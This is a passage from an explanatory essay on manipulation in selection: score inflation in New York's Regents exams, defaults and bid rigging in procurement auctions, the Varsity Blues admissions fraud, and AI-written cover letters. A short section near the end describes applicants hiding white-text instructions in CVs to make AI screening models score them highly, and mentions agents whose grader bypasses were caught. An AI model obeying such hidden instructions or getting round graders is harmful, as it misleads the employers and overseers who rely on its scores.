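*Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (Fang and Noe, 2018) gives candidates much more freedom over the gamble. Each candidate is strong or weak and can choose any spread of non-negative scores with a fixed average, which is higher for strong candidates. Suppose two candidates compete for one place, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. If strong candidates average 5 and weak ones 2, both types sometimes score in the same range, and the winner is weak two times in seven. If weak candidates average only 1, challenging strong ones isn't worth the risk, so weak candidates keep their scores between 0 and 2, while strong candidates score between 2 and 8.

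Tougher selection encourages weak candidates to gamble, and once they do, a larger pool no longer produces a better winner. Suppose half the candidates are strong, and strong candidates average twice as high as weak ones. If there is only one place, a strong candidate wins it two times in three, whether there are eight candidates or eight thousand. A selector who could see ability would find a strong candidate among the eight 99.6% of the time. The weak candidates stop challenging the strong when there are six places for the eight. If choosing a weak candidate is as bad as choosing a strong one is good, six is also the best number of places, even though the sixth goes to a weak candidate about 85% of the time. Fang and Noe (2022), in *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, apply the argument to promotions and conclude that lax standards can make selection more meritocratic.

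The way prizes are divided also affects how contestants spread their scores. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar model in which all contestants have the same average score. With ten contestants averaging 50, a single prize leads to scores between 0 and 500, half of them below 1. If everyone except the worst gets the same prize, scores run from 0 to about 55.6, and half are above 55. In a laboratory experiment, participants chose their own score distributions. As the model predicted, these included a few very high scores when rewards were concentrated on the winner, and a few very low ones when most people won. A single prize thus encourages the rare, very large boosts that do the most damage at the top.

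Such gambles can be honest. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) models scientists choosing between safe projects and risky ones that would matter more if they worked. In a large field with prizes for a quarter of the researchers, everyone picks a project with a 25% chance of success. If they can also publish in an ordinary journal, and an elite publication is worth twice as much, half of them play safe and the rest choose projects with a 50% chance of success. Extreme results at the top of a fierce competition may therefore reflect honest risk-taking.

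### Teachers who moved students over the line

New York's Regents exams are the clearest case of manipulation aimed at a pass mark. High-school students take them in five core subjects, each scored from 0 to 100, and must pass all five to graduate. In the 2000s, the standard diploma required 65, while 55 was enough for a lower diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the student's own school graded the papers, including essays and open questions where an extra point was a matter of judgement. The state also required schools to re-score maths and science papers marked from 60 to 64, which drew attention to students who had just missed 65.

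Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed 1.6 million core exams that about 515,000 New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They had no record of who changed which paper, so they estimated the total amount of manipulation from the distribution of scores. Scores just below the cutoffs of 55 and 65 were unusually rare, and scores at or just above them were unusually common, a pattern called bunching. Achievement should vary smoothly, so without manipulation nearly as many students should score 64 as 65.

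To measure it, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the cutoffs and used it to predict how many students would have had each score near the cutoffs without manipulation. The number missing below each cutoff was close to the surplus above it, as expected if teachers had moved students across. Averaging the two, they estimated that teachers had inflated about 5.8% of all core exams, and 44.5% of those close enough to a cutoff to be at risk of manipulation. Scores also bunched slightly at 75 and 85, which some colleges and advanced courses use as thresholds.

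Re-scoring only the near misses could produce some bunching even if every teacher was honest, since a second marking could raise a failing paper to a pass, but passing papers weren't marked again. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bunching was larger in English and social studies, where the re-scoring rule didn't apply. State tests for younger pupils in the city, which the state graded centrally, showed no comparable jumps at their cutoffs.

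Bunching reveals only manipulation that stops at a cutoff. If teachers had added three marks to every paper, the distribution would have moved up without a spike. Dee and colleagues cite a state review in which trained experts re-scored randomly chosen papers from June 2005 and gave 80% of the papers a lower score. Some leniency may have extended well beyond the cutoffs. Dee and colleagues' study is strong evidence that teachers aimed at the pass mark, but it can't establish that the highest scores were accurate.

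The teachers who inflated the scores were not the people being selected, and career incentives don't seem to explain what they did. Manipulation was about as common before the city and federal governments began holding schools accountable for results, and an experiment that paid teachers for better outcomes, mostly exam pass rates, had no effect on it. Dee and colleagues think altruism was an important motive, and a teacher who wants to spare a student the consequences of failing has no reason to raise a 63 to a 95.

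Among students near a cutoff at the same school, teachers were also more likely to raise the scores of those with better earlier results and behaviour. They may have been correcting results that seemed unfair, much as qualified applicants do when they fake their way over a raised standard. But they inflated 48.1% of at-risk exams for white and Asian students, compared with 43.7% for Black and Hispanic students. Black and Hispanic students still benefited more overall, because more of them scored near the cutoffs.

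Newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011, and that May the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers. At the 65 cutoff, the share of at-risk exams that were inflated fell from 63–73% in June 2010 to 13–17% a year later. In 2012, some schools joined a pilot in which teachers graded papers at central locations. Manipulation fell to about zero in those schools and stayed near 13% in the others. It disappeared in 2013, when all schools moved to central grading.

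The reforms also let the researchers measure how an inflated score affected students, by comparing those scoring in the 60s with those scoring 70 or more, before and after the change. In the published version of the study, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) estimate that inflating a score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. They suggest that a pass kept some students from dropping out, while others moved on without learning the basics properly.

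### When the line is close to the top

When the number of places is fixed, a cheat has to guess where the cutoff will fall. Suppose a cheat competes against 1,000 honest rivals, whose scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and wants to be 95% sure of a place. If there are 100 places, a score of 1.37 is enough, and about 85 rivals will still score higher. If there are 10 places, the cheat needs 2.55, and about five rivals will score higher. If there is only one place, the cheat needs 3.88, and usually no rival will score higher.

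Someone who cheats to get into a university with many places can therefore finish near the bottom of those admitted, below many honest candidates. As places become scarcer, fewer candidates finish above the cheat, until barely passing means finishing at the top. Barely passing also means finishing at the top when the selector sets the pass mark at the highest possible score, as in the exam where faking cost 1.6 per mark.

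Even when there is only one prize, a cheat doesn't always need an extreme score. A cheat who can see the rivals' scores in advance needs to beat the best of them by only one mark. The manipulated score is then the highest in the pool, but it may look ordinary next to winning scores from other years.

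## Do auctions favour bidders who will not keep their word?

A public buyer who wants a road resurfaced often runs a first-price procurement auction. The buyer describes the job and sets a reserve price, the most it will pay. Firms send in sealed bids, and the lowest bidder wins and does the job for the price it bid. A bid is a promise about work that hasn't started, unlike an exam mark, which records work a candidate has already done. A firm can therefore improve its score by promising a price it may not honour.

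Decarolis (2010), in *When the Highest Bidder Loses the Auction*, argued that when bids aren't binding, the firms that lose least by breaking their word are the most likely both to win and to default. (The title treats a bid as a discount, so the highest bidder offers the lowest price.) Decarolis (2018), in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, modelled this. Firms bid without knowing exactly what the job will cost. The winner finds out later, then either finishes the job at the promised price or walks away and pays a penalty. Defaulting hurts some firms more than others, because a court can seize more from a firm with plenty of capital, and a ban from one town's auctions hurts a local firm more than a distant one.

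Let c be a firm's ordinary cost, and suppose that with probability θ (theta) the job costs ε more. A firm that will finish whatever happens breaks even at a bid of

c + θε

A firm that will default if the job turns out expensive earns its bid minus c with probability 1 − θ, and loses the penalty p with probability θ. It breaks even at

c + θp / (1 − θ)

This is the lower figure whenever p is less than (1 − θ)ε.

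Suppose two firms can each do a job for €100,000, with one chance in five that bad ground adds €50,000. An established firm would lose €200,000 by defaulting, so it would always finish the job and must bid at least €110,000 to break even on average. A firm with few assets would lose only €10,000, so it would default if the ground were bad and could bid as low as €102,500. If it bids €109,000, it wins and expects to make €5,200. The established firm would expect to lose €1,000 at that price. The established firm can underbid its rival only if its ordinary cost is at least €7,500 lower.

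The buyer seems to have saved €1,000. But one time in five the winner walks away, and the buyer has to find another firm for what everyone now knows is a €150,000 job. The buyer's expected cost is therefore €115,200, even if it collects the penalty. Unreliable bidders also benefit the buyer, though, because reliable firms accept thinner margins when competing with them, as Decarolis shows.

With more bidders, the firms that might default are concentrated among the lowest bids. Suppose ten firms bid, their ordinary costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €5,000, and each adds the same margin to its break-even price. If one of them has the €10,000 penalty and the others always finish, that firm submits the lowest bid about 51% of the time. The low penalty shifts its bids down by a fixed amount, like the boost in the first Bayes example, so the lower a bid is, the more likely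 it is to have come from the firm that might default.

The advantage comes entirely from the difference in penalties. If defaulting cost every firm at least €40,000, no firm could gain by planning to default. Italian contractors usually provide guarantees worth about 20% of the contract, which in this example would shrink the advantage without removing it. The Miller Act requires a bond for the full contract amount on US federal works.

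### The switch in Turin

Italy introduced first-price auctions for public works in 1994, after large corruption scandals. Unreliable contractors then won with very low bids, and by 1998 the government had switched most contracts to a format that automatically rejects the lowest prices. In January 2003, the Municipality of Turin went back to first-price auctions, and the County of Turin followed two months later. The national government challenged the move in court, which stopped other cities from copying it until 2006.

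Decarolis (2014), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening*, used this staggered timing to measure the effect of the switch by comparing how results changed in Turin with how they changed over the same years in similar administrations that kept the old format. The estimates below are from the 2013 version of the study.

| Effect of first-price auctions | Municipality | County |
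|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the reserve price | up 12–14 points | up about 8 points |
| Cost overruns, as a share of the reserve price | up 4–7 points | about a third as large, not statistically significant |
| Delays, as a share of the planned time | up 19–39 points | about a third as large, not statistically significant |
| Time taken to award the contract | 24–34 days longer | 35–59 days longer |

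Prices fell sharply, but contractors then renegotiated. According to the published abstract, renegotiation erased at least half of the savings, although the estimates for the Municipality suggest between a third and a half. First-price auctions still left the buyers better off, since the final cost fell by about 8% of the reserve price.

The evidence for worse performance is weaker than the evidence for lower prices. When Decarolis allowed each administration to have its own trend over time, the effects on overruns and delays were no longer statistically significant. No contractor in the 2018 study's data defaulted, but contractors asked for more money and the buyers often paid. That fits the model, in which contractors need only a credible threat to walk away. However, the winner's curse or contractors taking too few precautions would also produce low bids followed by overruns, and Decarolis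 leaves open which explanation is correct.

The Municipality and the County differed in how thoroughly they screened bids. In Italian first-price auctions, the buyer's engineers examine the lowest bid and can ask the firm to justify it. If they find it unrealistic, they reject it and move on to the next. They rejected the lowest price in about 10% of auctions. The County's awards slowed more after the switch, which suggests closer screening. Its contracts showed no clear rise in overruns, but its discounts also grew less. Decarolis concludes that screening prevented worse performance but delayed awards and gave up about a third of the initial savings. Some savings disappear because firms that expect scrutiny avoid bidding suspiciously low.

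This conclusion depends heavily on a comparison between two administrations that also differed in other ways. The County, for instance, had a tighter budget and so less room to pay for overruns. Decarolis estimates that the engineers' time cost no more than about €19,000 per auction, which seems cheap. But small towns had no engineers or lawyers to spare, and their complaints helped persuade the government to bring the old format back in 2011.

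Buyers can also make firms that break their promises less likely to win future contracts. In *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2023), Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues studied a buyer that began to score suppliers on past performance as well as price. The share of audited safety and quality standards that suppliers met rose from 25% to 90%, at almost no extra cost to the buyer.

In online auctions, however, a bad reputation can help the bidder who has it. Engelmann, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Second-Chance Offers and Buyer Reputation*, model a sale in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the winner doesn't pay, the seller offers the item to the runner-up at the runner-up's own bid, which eBay calls a second-chance offer. Suppose a reliable bidder values the item at €80 and has one rival, who is equally likely to value it at any amount from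 €0 to €100. If the rival always pays, the reliable bidder should bid €80. If the rival is known to default one time in five, the best bid is about €73, and if the rival defaults two times in five, it is €40. The best bid falls because a reliable bidder who loses may still get the item at the price they bid.

The unreliable rival therefore wins more often and pays less, without bidding higher. Banning this rival would cost the seller money, because the rival's bids push up the price when someone else wins. In laboratory auctions, reliable bidders did lower their bids against a rival who was very likely to default, but they largely ignored a modest risk of default.

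### Steering the average

The format Turin abandoned is an average-bid auction, in which the firm whose bid is closest to some average of the bids wins. Versions exist in China, Japan, Taiwan, Florida and elsewhere. Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, illustrate the Italian rule with 50 firms that offer discounts of 1%, 2% and so on up to 50%. The buyer sets aside the five highest and five lowest discounts and averages the rest, which gives 25.5%. It then averages the remaining discounts above that figure, which gives 35.5%. The highest discount below this second average wins, so the contract goes to the firm that offered 35%. In a first-price auction, the firm that offered 50% would have won.

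Average-bid auctions remove the advantage of firms that might default, but they also remove the reason to offer a good price. Decarolis proves that if firms bid independently, they should all bid the reserve price, because anyone who offers a discount alone is excluded. A lottery then decides the winner. In practice, firms did offer discounts, clustered around what they expected others to offer. Decarolis (2018) estimates that these auctions still fail to select the lowest bidder two times in three and raise the cost of doing the work by about a sixth.

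Anyone who controls several bids can also manipulate the auction by moving the average. Suppose 40 independent firms each offer a discount of 12%, and a group of ten firms wants the contract. If the group also bids 12%, it has a 20% chance of winning the lottery. Suppose instead that nine of its members offer 20% and one offers 13%. After the buyer sets aside the five highest and five lowest discounts, the first average is 12.8% and the second is 18.6%. The highest discount below 18.6% is now 13%, so the group is certain to win. The nine best offers in this auction are all manipulated bids that the group meant to lose.

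In 2008, a court in Turin found that eight cartels, made up of 95 firms, had rigged the city's average-bid auctions. Bruno Bresciani, whom the court sentenced to seven years in prison, said that firms from outside the region "used to come with 20, 30 or 40 bids". Each firm could legally submit only one, so some set up shell companies to submit more. Conley and Decarolis developed statistical tests to detect bids that moved the average and firms that entered auctions together, and tried them on 276 of the rigged auctions. The tests detected seven of the eight cartels, missing one that had rarely coordinated its bids.

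Conley and Decarolis applied the tests to 802 later auctions in northern Italy and found signs of coordinated groups in at least 30% of them. The switch to first-price auctions for some contracts drove 774 firms out of that market, including 159 from the suspected groups. Many were probably shell companies that were no longer useful.

The buyers may have gained from the manipulation. The average winning discount was 13%, whereas firms bidding independently should have offered none. Conley and Decarolis argue that groups competing to steer the average bid pushed discounts up, at the expense of honest firms, which won less often and at worse prices.

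### Opportunism and fraud

A low bid from a firm with little to lose is opportunistic but not necessarily fraudulent, because the firm will do the work at that price if costs stay low. It is still manipulation if the firm knows it will demand more money or walk away when costs rise, because its price is then low for a reason other than efficiency.

Fraud involves deceiving the buyer or the other bidders, for example by having a shell company pose as an independent competitor. In two common kinds of auction fraud, the deception is a bid meant to lose.

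The first is shill bidding, in which a seller secretly bids on their own item, or has a friend bid, to push up the price. (Conley and Decarolis also call the Turin shell companies shills, but those worked for bidders.) Suppose two genuine bidders would pay up to €100 and €60 for a painting. An open auction would end just above €60. If a planted bidder stays in until €95, the genuine buyer pays just over €95. But if the planted bidder goes to €101, the genuine buyer drops out and the seller is left with the painting.

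The seller doesn't know the genuine buyer's limit. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between €60 and €100, and that the seller could still get €60 for the painting if it doesn't sell at the auction. The planted bidder should then stop at €80, which gains the seller €10 on average. If the seller could get only €40 for the unsold painting, the planted bidder should stop at €70. The planted bidder aims to come second, so an investigator who examines only the winner will find an honest buyer who paid too much. How often this happens is hard to measure, because a planted bidder who stops in time looks like any other losing bidder.

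Second-chance offers give a shill less reason to stop bidding. If a seller's planted bidder makes the highest bid by accident, the seller can report that the winner didn't pay and offer the painting to the runner-up. If the site lets people enter their maximum bid in advance and the genuine buyer has entered €100, the offer is at €100, which is more than the careful shill would have obtained.

### Cover bids and missing losers

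The other kind of fraud is bid rigging, in which firms that should be competing agree on who will win. The chosen firm bids high enough to make a comfortable profit, and its partners submit even higher cover bids to make the auction look competitive. The winning bid is as false as the cover bids, so if every bidder belongs to the cartel, a bid's rank does not help identify manipulation. An investigator has to look at how the bids relate to each other over many auctions.

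Japanese public works auctions provide a good test because the government keeps some reserve prices secret. If every bid is above the reserve price, the firms bid again. When the two lowest bids are almost equal, honest competitors should have roughly even chances of bidding lowest the second time. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, report that in auctions from 2003 to 2005 the same firm was lowest again more than 95% of the time, even after a near tie. The firms in second and third place swapped about half the time, as they would if neither was trying to win. Using this method, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2014), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, identified about 1,000 firms whose bidding was inconsistent with competition. Those firms had won about 7,600 projects worth about $8.6 billion, close to a fifth of all the projects.

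In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) also found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning one. A wide gap in one auction is weak evidence of noncompetitive bidding. In the Italian first-price auctions that Conley and Decarolis studied, the winner beat the runner-up by about 5% of the reserve price on average. A shortage of close losing bids over many auctions is suspicious because it means that winners could have charged more and still won the contract.

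The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a firm regularly bids 95% of the reserve price and could bid 97% instead. If its cost is c, on the same scale, the higher bid would raise its profit on each contract from 95 − c to 97 − c. Staying at 95 makes sense only if the higher bid would lose the firm at least this fraction of its wins:

2 / (97 − c)

For a firm with costs of 80, bidding 95 rather than 97 makes sense only if the higher bid would lose it at least about 12% of its wins. An investigator doesn't know the firm's costs, but they can't be below zero, and even at zero the figure is about 2%. If so few rivals bid between 95 and 97 that the firm would lose a smaller share than that, 95 can't be the best competitive bid, whatever the firm's costs. Less extreme gaps might have an honest explanation, so Chassang and colleagues claim only that extreme forms of the pattern rule out competition.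 Their tests also allow for firms with different information and costs that change over time.

One explanation for why a cartel would also give up this money is that it needs a safety margin. Muto (2025) models repeated auctions in which the best intended offer sometimes loses, because a firm makes a mistake or because the buyer also gives subjective marks for quality. The cartel's losers then keep their offers well away from the chosen winner's, and the gap widens with uncertainty. In Japanese data, the gaps in rigged auctions were larger when quality counted as well as price, which fits the model.

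A cartel may also worry that its own members will cheat. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner studied a convicted cartel that hid the winning bid from the members assigned to lose when it thought one of them might undercut the winner. In their model, the chosen firm also varies its bid at random, so a member who wants to steal the contract can't tell how low to bid. They estimate that randomising could have raised the cartel's profits by about 56%. Losers who don't know the winning bid have to bid above the whole range it might fall in, which leaves a gap between the winning bid and theirs.

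Near ties can expose a cartel in other ways. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio, colluded on school milk contracts by letting each school district's existing supplier win. Chassang and Kawai report that even when two bids there were almost equal, the winner was much more likely than the loser to be the existing supplier. Elsewhere in Ohio, narrow winners and narrow losers were about equally likely to be existing suppliers.

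### What suspected cartels did when they got a letter

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, told some suspected firms how their bids pointed to collusion. The firms were bidding for construction work from a Japanese ministry that divides each bidder's quality points by its price and awards the contract to the bidder with the highest score. When competing firms nearly tie, chance decides which one wins, so over many auctions narrow winners and narrow losers should bid the same price on average. In a cartel, the narrow losers' prices may be much higher, because when the cartel picks a firm with few quality points to win, that firm has to bid low and partners with more points have to bid well above it to lose.

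Kawai and Nakabayashi tested just over 4,000 firms and identified 240 whose bids looked clearly uncompetitive. In February 2019 they randomly chose 107 of these firms and sent each a letter explaining the test and showing the firm its own result. The other 133 received no letter.

Before the letters, narrow losers in the first group had charged about 2% more than the winner. Afterwards the difference was 0.3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Among firms that got no letter, it went from 1.9% to 1.4%. A drop this much larger in the first group would arise by chance about 5% of the time. (A second test, based on firms with nearly equal prices, moved the same way but not significantly.)

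Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price, although real competition should have lowered them. Losing firms began to bid above the reserve price more often, which made their bids invalid. The ministry gives invalid bids the lowest possible quality mark or none, so these bids no longer look like near ties and the test leaves them out. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms probably went on colluding and hid the evidence. But bidding above the reserve price is much like not bidding, which investigators already treat as a sign of a cartel, so the change also made the firms easier to catch with a different test.

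Making it harder for a cartel to control an auction's outcome may work better than a warning. Chassang and Kawai report that prices fell when the ministry first added quality marks to its auctions, although they argue that prices should have risen in a competitive market. The marks were subjective enough that a cartel could no longer be sure its chosen firm would win.

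## How is gaming distributed in admissions and hiring?

From about 2011, Rick Singer, a college counsellor in California, sold wealthy parents two ways of getting their children into selective US universities. He tried to avoid suspicion from the start. In March 2019, the Department of Justice announced charges against 33 of the parents, in a case widely known as Operation Varsity Blues. Singer later received more than three years in prison, according to the IRS's *Architect of nationwide college admissions scheme sentenced to more than three years*.

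Much of the detail comes from FBI agent Laura Smith's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, which quotes emails and recorded phone calls. It refers to Singer and his test-taker, Mark Riddell, only as cooperating witnesses, but a Department of Justice charging document names both men and describes them in matching terms. The affidavit contains allegations, not all of which held up. Law360 reported that an appeals court overturned most of one parent's conviction.

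### Test scores made to order

The first route was cheating on the SAT or ACT, the US college entrance exams. Parents got a medical report saying their child had a learning disability, which could entitle the child to extra time and a private room. They then moved the exam to one of two test centres where Singer had bribed the administrator. Riddell took the exam himself, gave the student answers, or corrected the answer sheet afterwards. Parents typically paid between $15,000 and $75,000 per test, and many of the students didn't know about the cheating.

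Singer claimed that Riddell could score within a point of any target on the ACT, which has a maximum of 36. He quoted one father a flat $75,000 for whatever score the family wanted. A higher score therefore added nothing to the price, but it increased the risk of getting caught, and the scores people asked for show how much they worried about that risk.

This father's daughter had reached 22 in practice tests. He first suggested 30 or 31 and later said he didn't want a score above 32 because it would be "hard to justify". Another father complained that his daughter's altered SAT score was only 1380 out of 1600 and asked whether it could have been 1550. Singer replied that, given her grades, he "would have got investigated for sure". When two students took the ACT together, Riddell told them to get different questions wrong.

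If a student had already taken the exam honestly, Singer typically told Riddell to keep the second score within 30% of the first. A student with an honest 20 on the ACT could then rise to 26, and one with an honest 28 could reach the maximum. Stronger students could get larger boosts, so the cheaters with the highest altered scores would tend to be those who had scored highest honestly. Students with no earlier score had more freedom, since only their grades and practice tests could expose the cheating.

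The restraint had limits, since two students got 35, and Singer said that one of them would have scored 23 on her own. Eight of the altered ACT scores that Smith lists fall between 30 and 35. These are very high by national standards, as was the 1380, which was higher than about 96% of SAT scores. But Singer told one couple that their daughter would need between the mid-1400s and 1500 to be a solid candidate for universities like Georgetown. An altered score could therefore be near the top nationally but ordinary among applicants to a selective university.

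The parents mostly paid to get their children's scores over a threshold. Singer's pitch was that afterwards "the test score's no longer an issue". Their motive was much closer to that of the New York teachers who nudged exam papers over a cutoff than to that of someone competing for first place. An investigator who looked only at perfect scores would have missed all eight of those ACT results. Comparing each score with the student's grades would have worked better, and Singer said he feared that check.

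### A separate queue for athletes

The second route didn't require a high test score. Parents paid Singer about $25 million between 2011 and 2018 to bribe coaches and university administrators, who presented the children as recruited athletes or put them in other favoured categories. Some of the children didn't play the sport they were supposedly recruited for.

This worked because universities judge recruited athletes by different criteria than other applicants. Georgetown set aside about 158 places a year for its coaches' choices. Wake Forest set aside about 128, and typically admitted any recruit who met certain minimum academic standards. The Department of Justice (2019) states in its charging document against Singer that recruits had better prospects of admission, in some cases significantly better, than other applicants with similar grades and test scores.

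Singer used the lower academic standard for recruits as a selling point. He told one father that his daughter was unlikely to get into the University of Southern California (USC) on her academic record, but that her chances would be much better as a recruit. He told another that his daughter was at or just below the "low end" of USC's standards. Recruits still had to meet some academic standard, though. According to Singer, Stanford turned down one boy because his grades were too low even for a supposed athlete, and USC made one girl's offer conditional on keeping a grade average of at least 3.3 out of 4.

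Singer's clients were also drawn to his method, which he called the "side door", because they wanted a guarantee of admission. He said the "back door", a donation to the university, cost ten times as much and bought only a second look at the application.

The false athletic profiles also had to be believable. Singer planned to present one boy as an American football kicker, although his school had no football team. Kickers often train at outside camps, so the lack of a school record wouldn't look odd. Singer also objected to a photograph of a supposed water polo player because the boy was standing on the bottom of the pool and was too far out of the water.

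These applicants used manipulation to enter a different queue, and they could be among the academically weakest students admitted. An auditor who ranked a year's intake by test score and worked down from the top might reach them last. Mismatches between applicants and their claims were more revealing. By Singer's account, a high-school counsellor grew suspicious of two girls presented as rowers because the counsellor didn't believe either of them rowed.

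The prosecution can't show how common such fraud was at each level of academic ability, because investigators built the case from informants and wiretaps, and the people in it were connected to one man, Singer. His own figures are not a reliable substitute. While selling the scheme to a client, he said he had arranged 761 side doors. He told a coach that he had done 760 that year and 96 the year before, so that the coach could use those figures to persuade other coaches to join.

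### When everyone can write a good letter

Applicants can also raise their scores without lying. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short letter. In April 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that writes the letter with AI, using the job description and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who used the button, but the site records this for every applicant, including those nobody hired.

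Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the cover letters from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how closely each letter addressed the specific job. Letters that a worker had copied almost unchanged from another application received no points for tailoring.

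Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a high-scoring letter was good evidence that a worker would do the job well. Applications with the highest-scoring letters led to jobs at nearly four times the average rate. Among hired workers, each extra point on the letter was associated with about a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of earning a five-star rating. Workers took a minute and a half on average to read the job description and write the letter, so the letter could hardly have shown much skill. Galdin and Silbert argue that it showed effort. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more closely tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to earn five stars.

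AI broke that connection. Letters written with the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all letters before ChatGPT, and those that took longest to write tended to score lower. In the last four months of the data, applicants were hired at about the same rate whatever their letter scored, and a high score no longer predicted a five-star rating for the job.

AI use concentrated at the top of the letter scores. The median score was 12.2 for letters written with the tool and 6.4 for all letters from the same months. Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable. The site sold the tool, and workers who use it don't deceive anyone about their experience, but it raises their scores without the effort that used to make the scores informative.

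Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications on the same site from January to September 2023. They measured how well the keywords in each letter matched the job description, and compared workers whose plans included the tool with workers whose plans didn't. Using the tool improved the match by 1.3 standard deviations. Access to it most helped workers who had previously written generic letters.

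Both studies found that employers responded by paying less attention to the letters. (A callback here means that the employer contacted the applicant for a private conversation.)

| Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average letter score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 | Galdin and Silbert |
| Price cut that helps as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 | Galdin and Silbert |
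| Strength of the link between a well-matched letter and callbacks | 100 | 48 | Cui and colleagues |
| Strength of the link between past reputation and callbacks | 100 | 122 | Cui and colleagues |

A better letter still has some value in the price figures, even though the raw hiring rate was flat, because those figures adjust for things like the worker's reputation and country.

Employers became more sceptical of everyone's letters. Cui and colleagues found that the link between letters and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT, which the site's records don't capture. People who still wrote their own letters therefore lost part of the reward for it. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted the letters more than newcomers did.

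It's less clear who gained. Workers with access to the tool seemed to get about 5% more callbacks, but that estimate doesn't hold under modest changes to the assumptions behind the comparison. The greater weight on reputation probably helped established workers and hurt people looking for their first job on the site. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion in the five months after the launch.

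Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market from data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the market without letters. Employers in the simulation hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because abler workers tended to have higher costs and so lost out when price mattered more. Employers gained less than 1%, because paying about 5% less made up for hiring less able workers. These results describe a market in which letters reveal nothing, not actual hiring after AI arrived. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers still gave letters some weight in 2024.

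A high score can stop distinguishing strong candidates from weak ones even without fraud. In a hypothetical pool, half the workers are strong and half are weak. Without AI, 60% of the strong workers and 20% of the weak ones write a tailored letter, so three out of four tailored letters come from strong workers. Then everyone gets a tool that tailors 90% of the letters that would have been generic. With the tool, 96% of strong workers and 92% of weak ones send a tailored letter. Only 51% of those letters come from strong workers, so an employer who picks among them does barely better than one who picks at random.

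A third of generic letters still come from strong workers, so a generic letter is as informative as before, but only 6% of letters are now generic. The score can still help an employer reject a few applicants at the bottom, but it has become nearly useless at the top, even though a fraud investigator would find nothing wrong.

### Writing for a machine

When employers have an AI model read applications first, applicants can tailor their applications to the model. One trick is to hide an instruction in a CV to rate the candidate highly, for instance in white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't notice.

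Where these applicants rank depends on how the software handles hidden text. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants hide such an instruction, and it gets five of them full marks. If five honest applicants also earn full marks, half of the perfect scores are fake. If the employer removes hidden text before scoring, the instruction has no effect. If the employer rejects every CV that contains hidden text, all ten cheats end up at the bottom, like the agents whose bypasses the *SWE-Marathon* graders caught.

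A screening model that scores AI-written prose higher would have a milder effect, and applicants wouldn't need to hide anything. If half of all applicants use AI and this raises their scores by half a standard deviation, AI users make up 47% of applicants at the average score for non-users and 71% of those two standard deviations above it. An employer who reads only the top applications might conclude that better candidates use AI, even though the scoring bias accounts for the whole difference.

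These percentages follow from assumptions, and measuring the real rates would require checking every CV an employer receives. Even then, AI-written applications would be hard to count because, as Cui and colleagues point out, tools for detecting AI text are error-prone. This is why the site's own records are so useful. Figures from other companies often measure something else. For example, LinkedIn reported in 2025 that job applications had risen 45% in a year. Many people blame AI, but its share of the increase is a guess.

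### Checking only the people who got in

The Freelancer.com records come closest to covering applicants at every score level. They show who used the site's AI writing tool, whether or not an employer hired them, so researchers don't have to infer AI use from success. But the records have large gaps, because they don't identify letters written with outside tools or lies about past experience.

Data on work quality also exist only for workers who were hired, which can distort comparisons between them. An employer who hires someone with a poor letter has probably seen something else to like, such as a good answer in a private conversation. Hired workers with poor letters are then better than applicants with poor letters in general, which makes letters look less informative than they are. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge this problem and think it made their pre-ChatGPT estimates too low.

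The same gap is usually worse in fraud investigations. Universities and employers have little reason to check the records or call the referees of applicants they have rejected. The cases that come to light therefore mostly involve people who were admitted or hired, whatever the true pattern is.

Suppose a university admits 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants, and 2% of those admitted and 6% of those rejected have falsified something. That makes 20 cases among the admitted applicants and 540 among the rejected ones, who account for 96% of all cases. If the university checks only the students it admits, it will find cases only among them, and falsification could appear to be concentrated at the top.

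Gaming can still falsely appear concentrated at the top when the university checks only a few rejected applicants. If it checks half of those it admits and 1% of those it rejects, it should find about 10 cases among the admitted and 5 among the rejected, so roughly two-thirds of the known cases are among the admitted. To correct for this, the university has to divide the number of cases found in each group by the fraction of that group it checked. This gives estimates of 20 cases among the admitted (10 / 0.5) and 540 among the rejected (5.4 / 0.01, using the exact expected number).

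That correction is impossible if nobody checks the rejected applicants, because there is nothing to divide. The university must also choose at random whom to check within each group, much as Chicago's schools retested some randomly chosen classrooms alongside the suspicious ones. Checking 1% of the rejected applicants adds only 90 files, and if the rate of manipulation is 6%, the chance that all 90 are clean is about 0.4%.

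## Are manipulators over-represented at the top of rankings?

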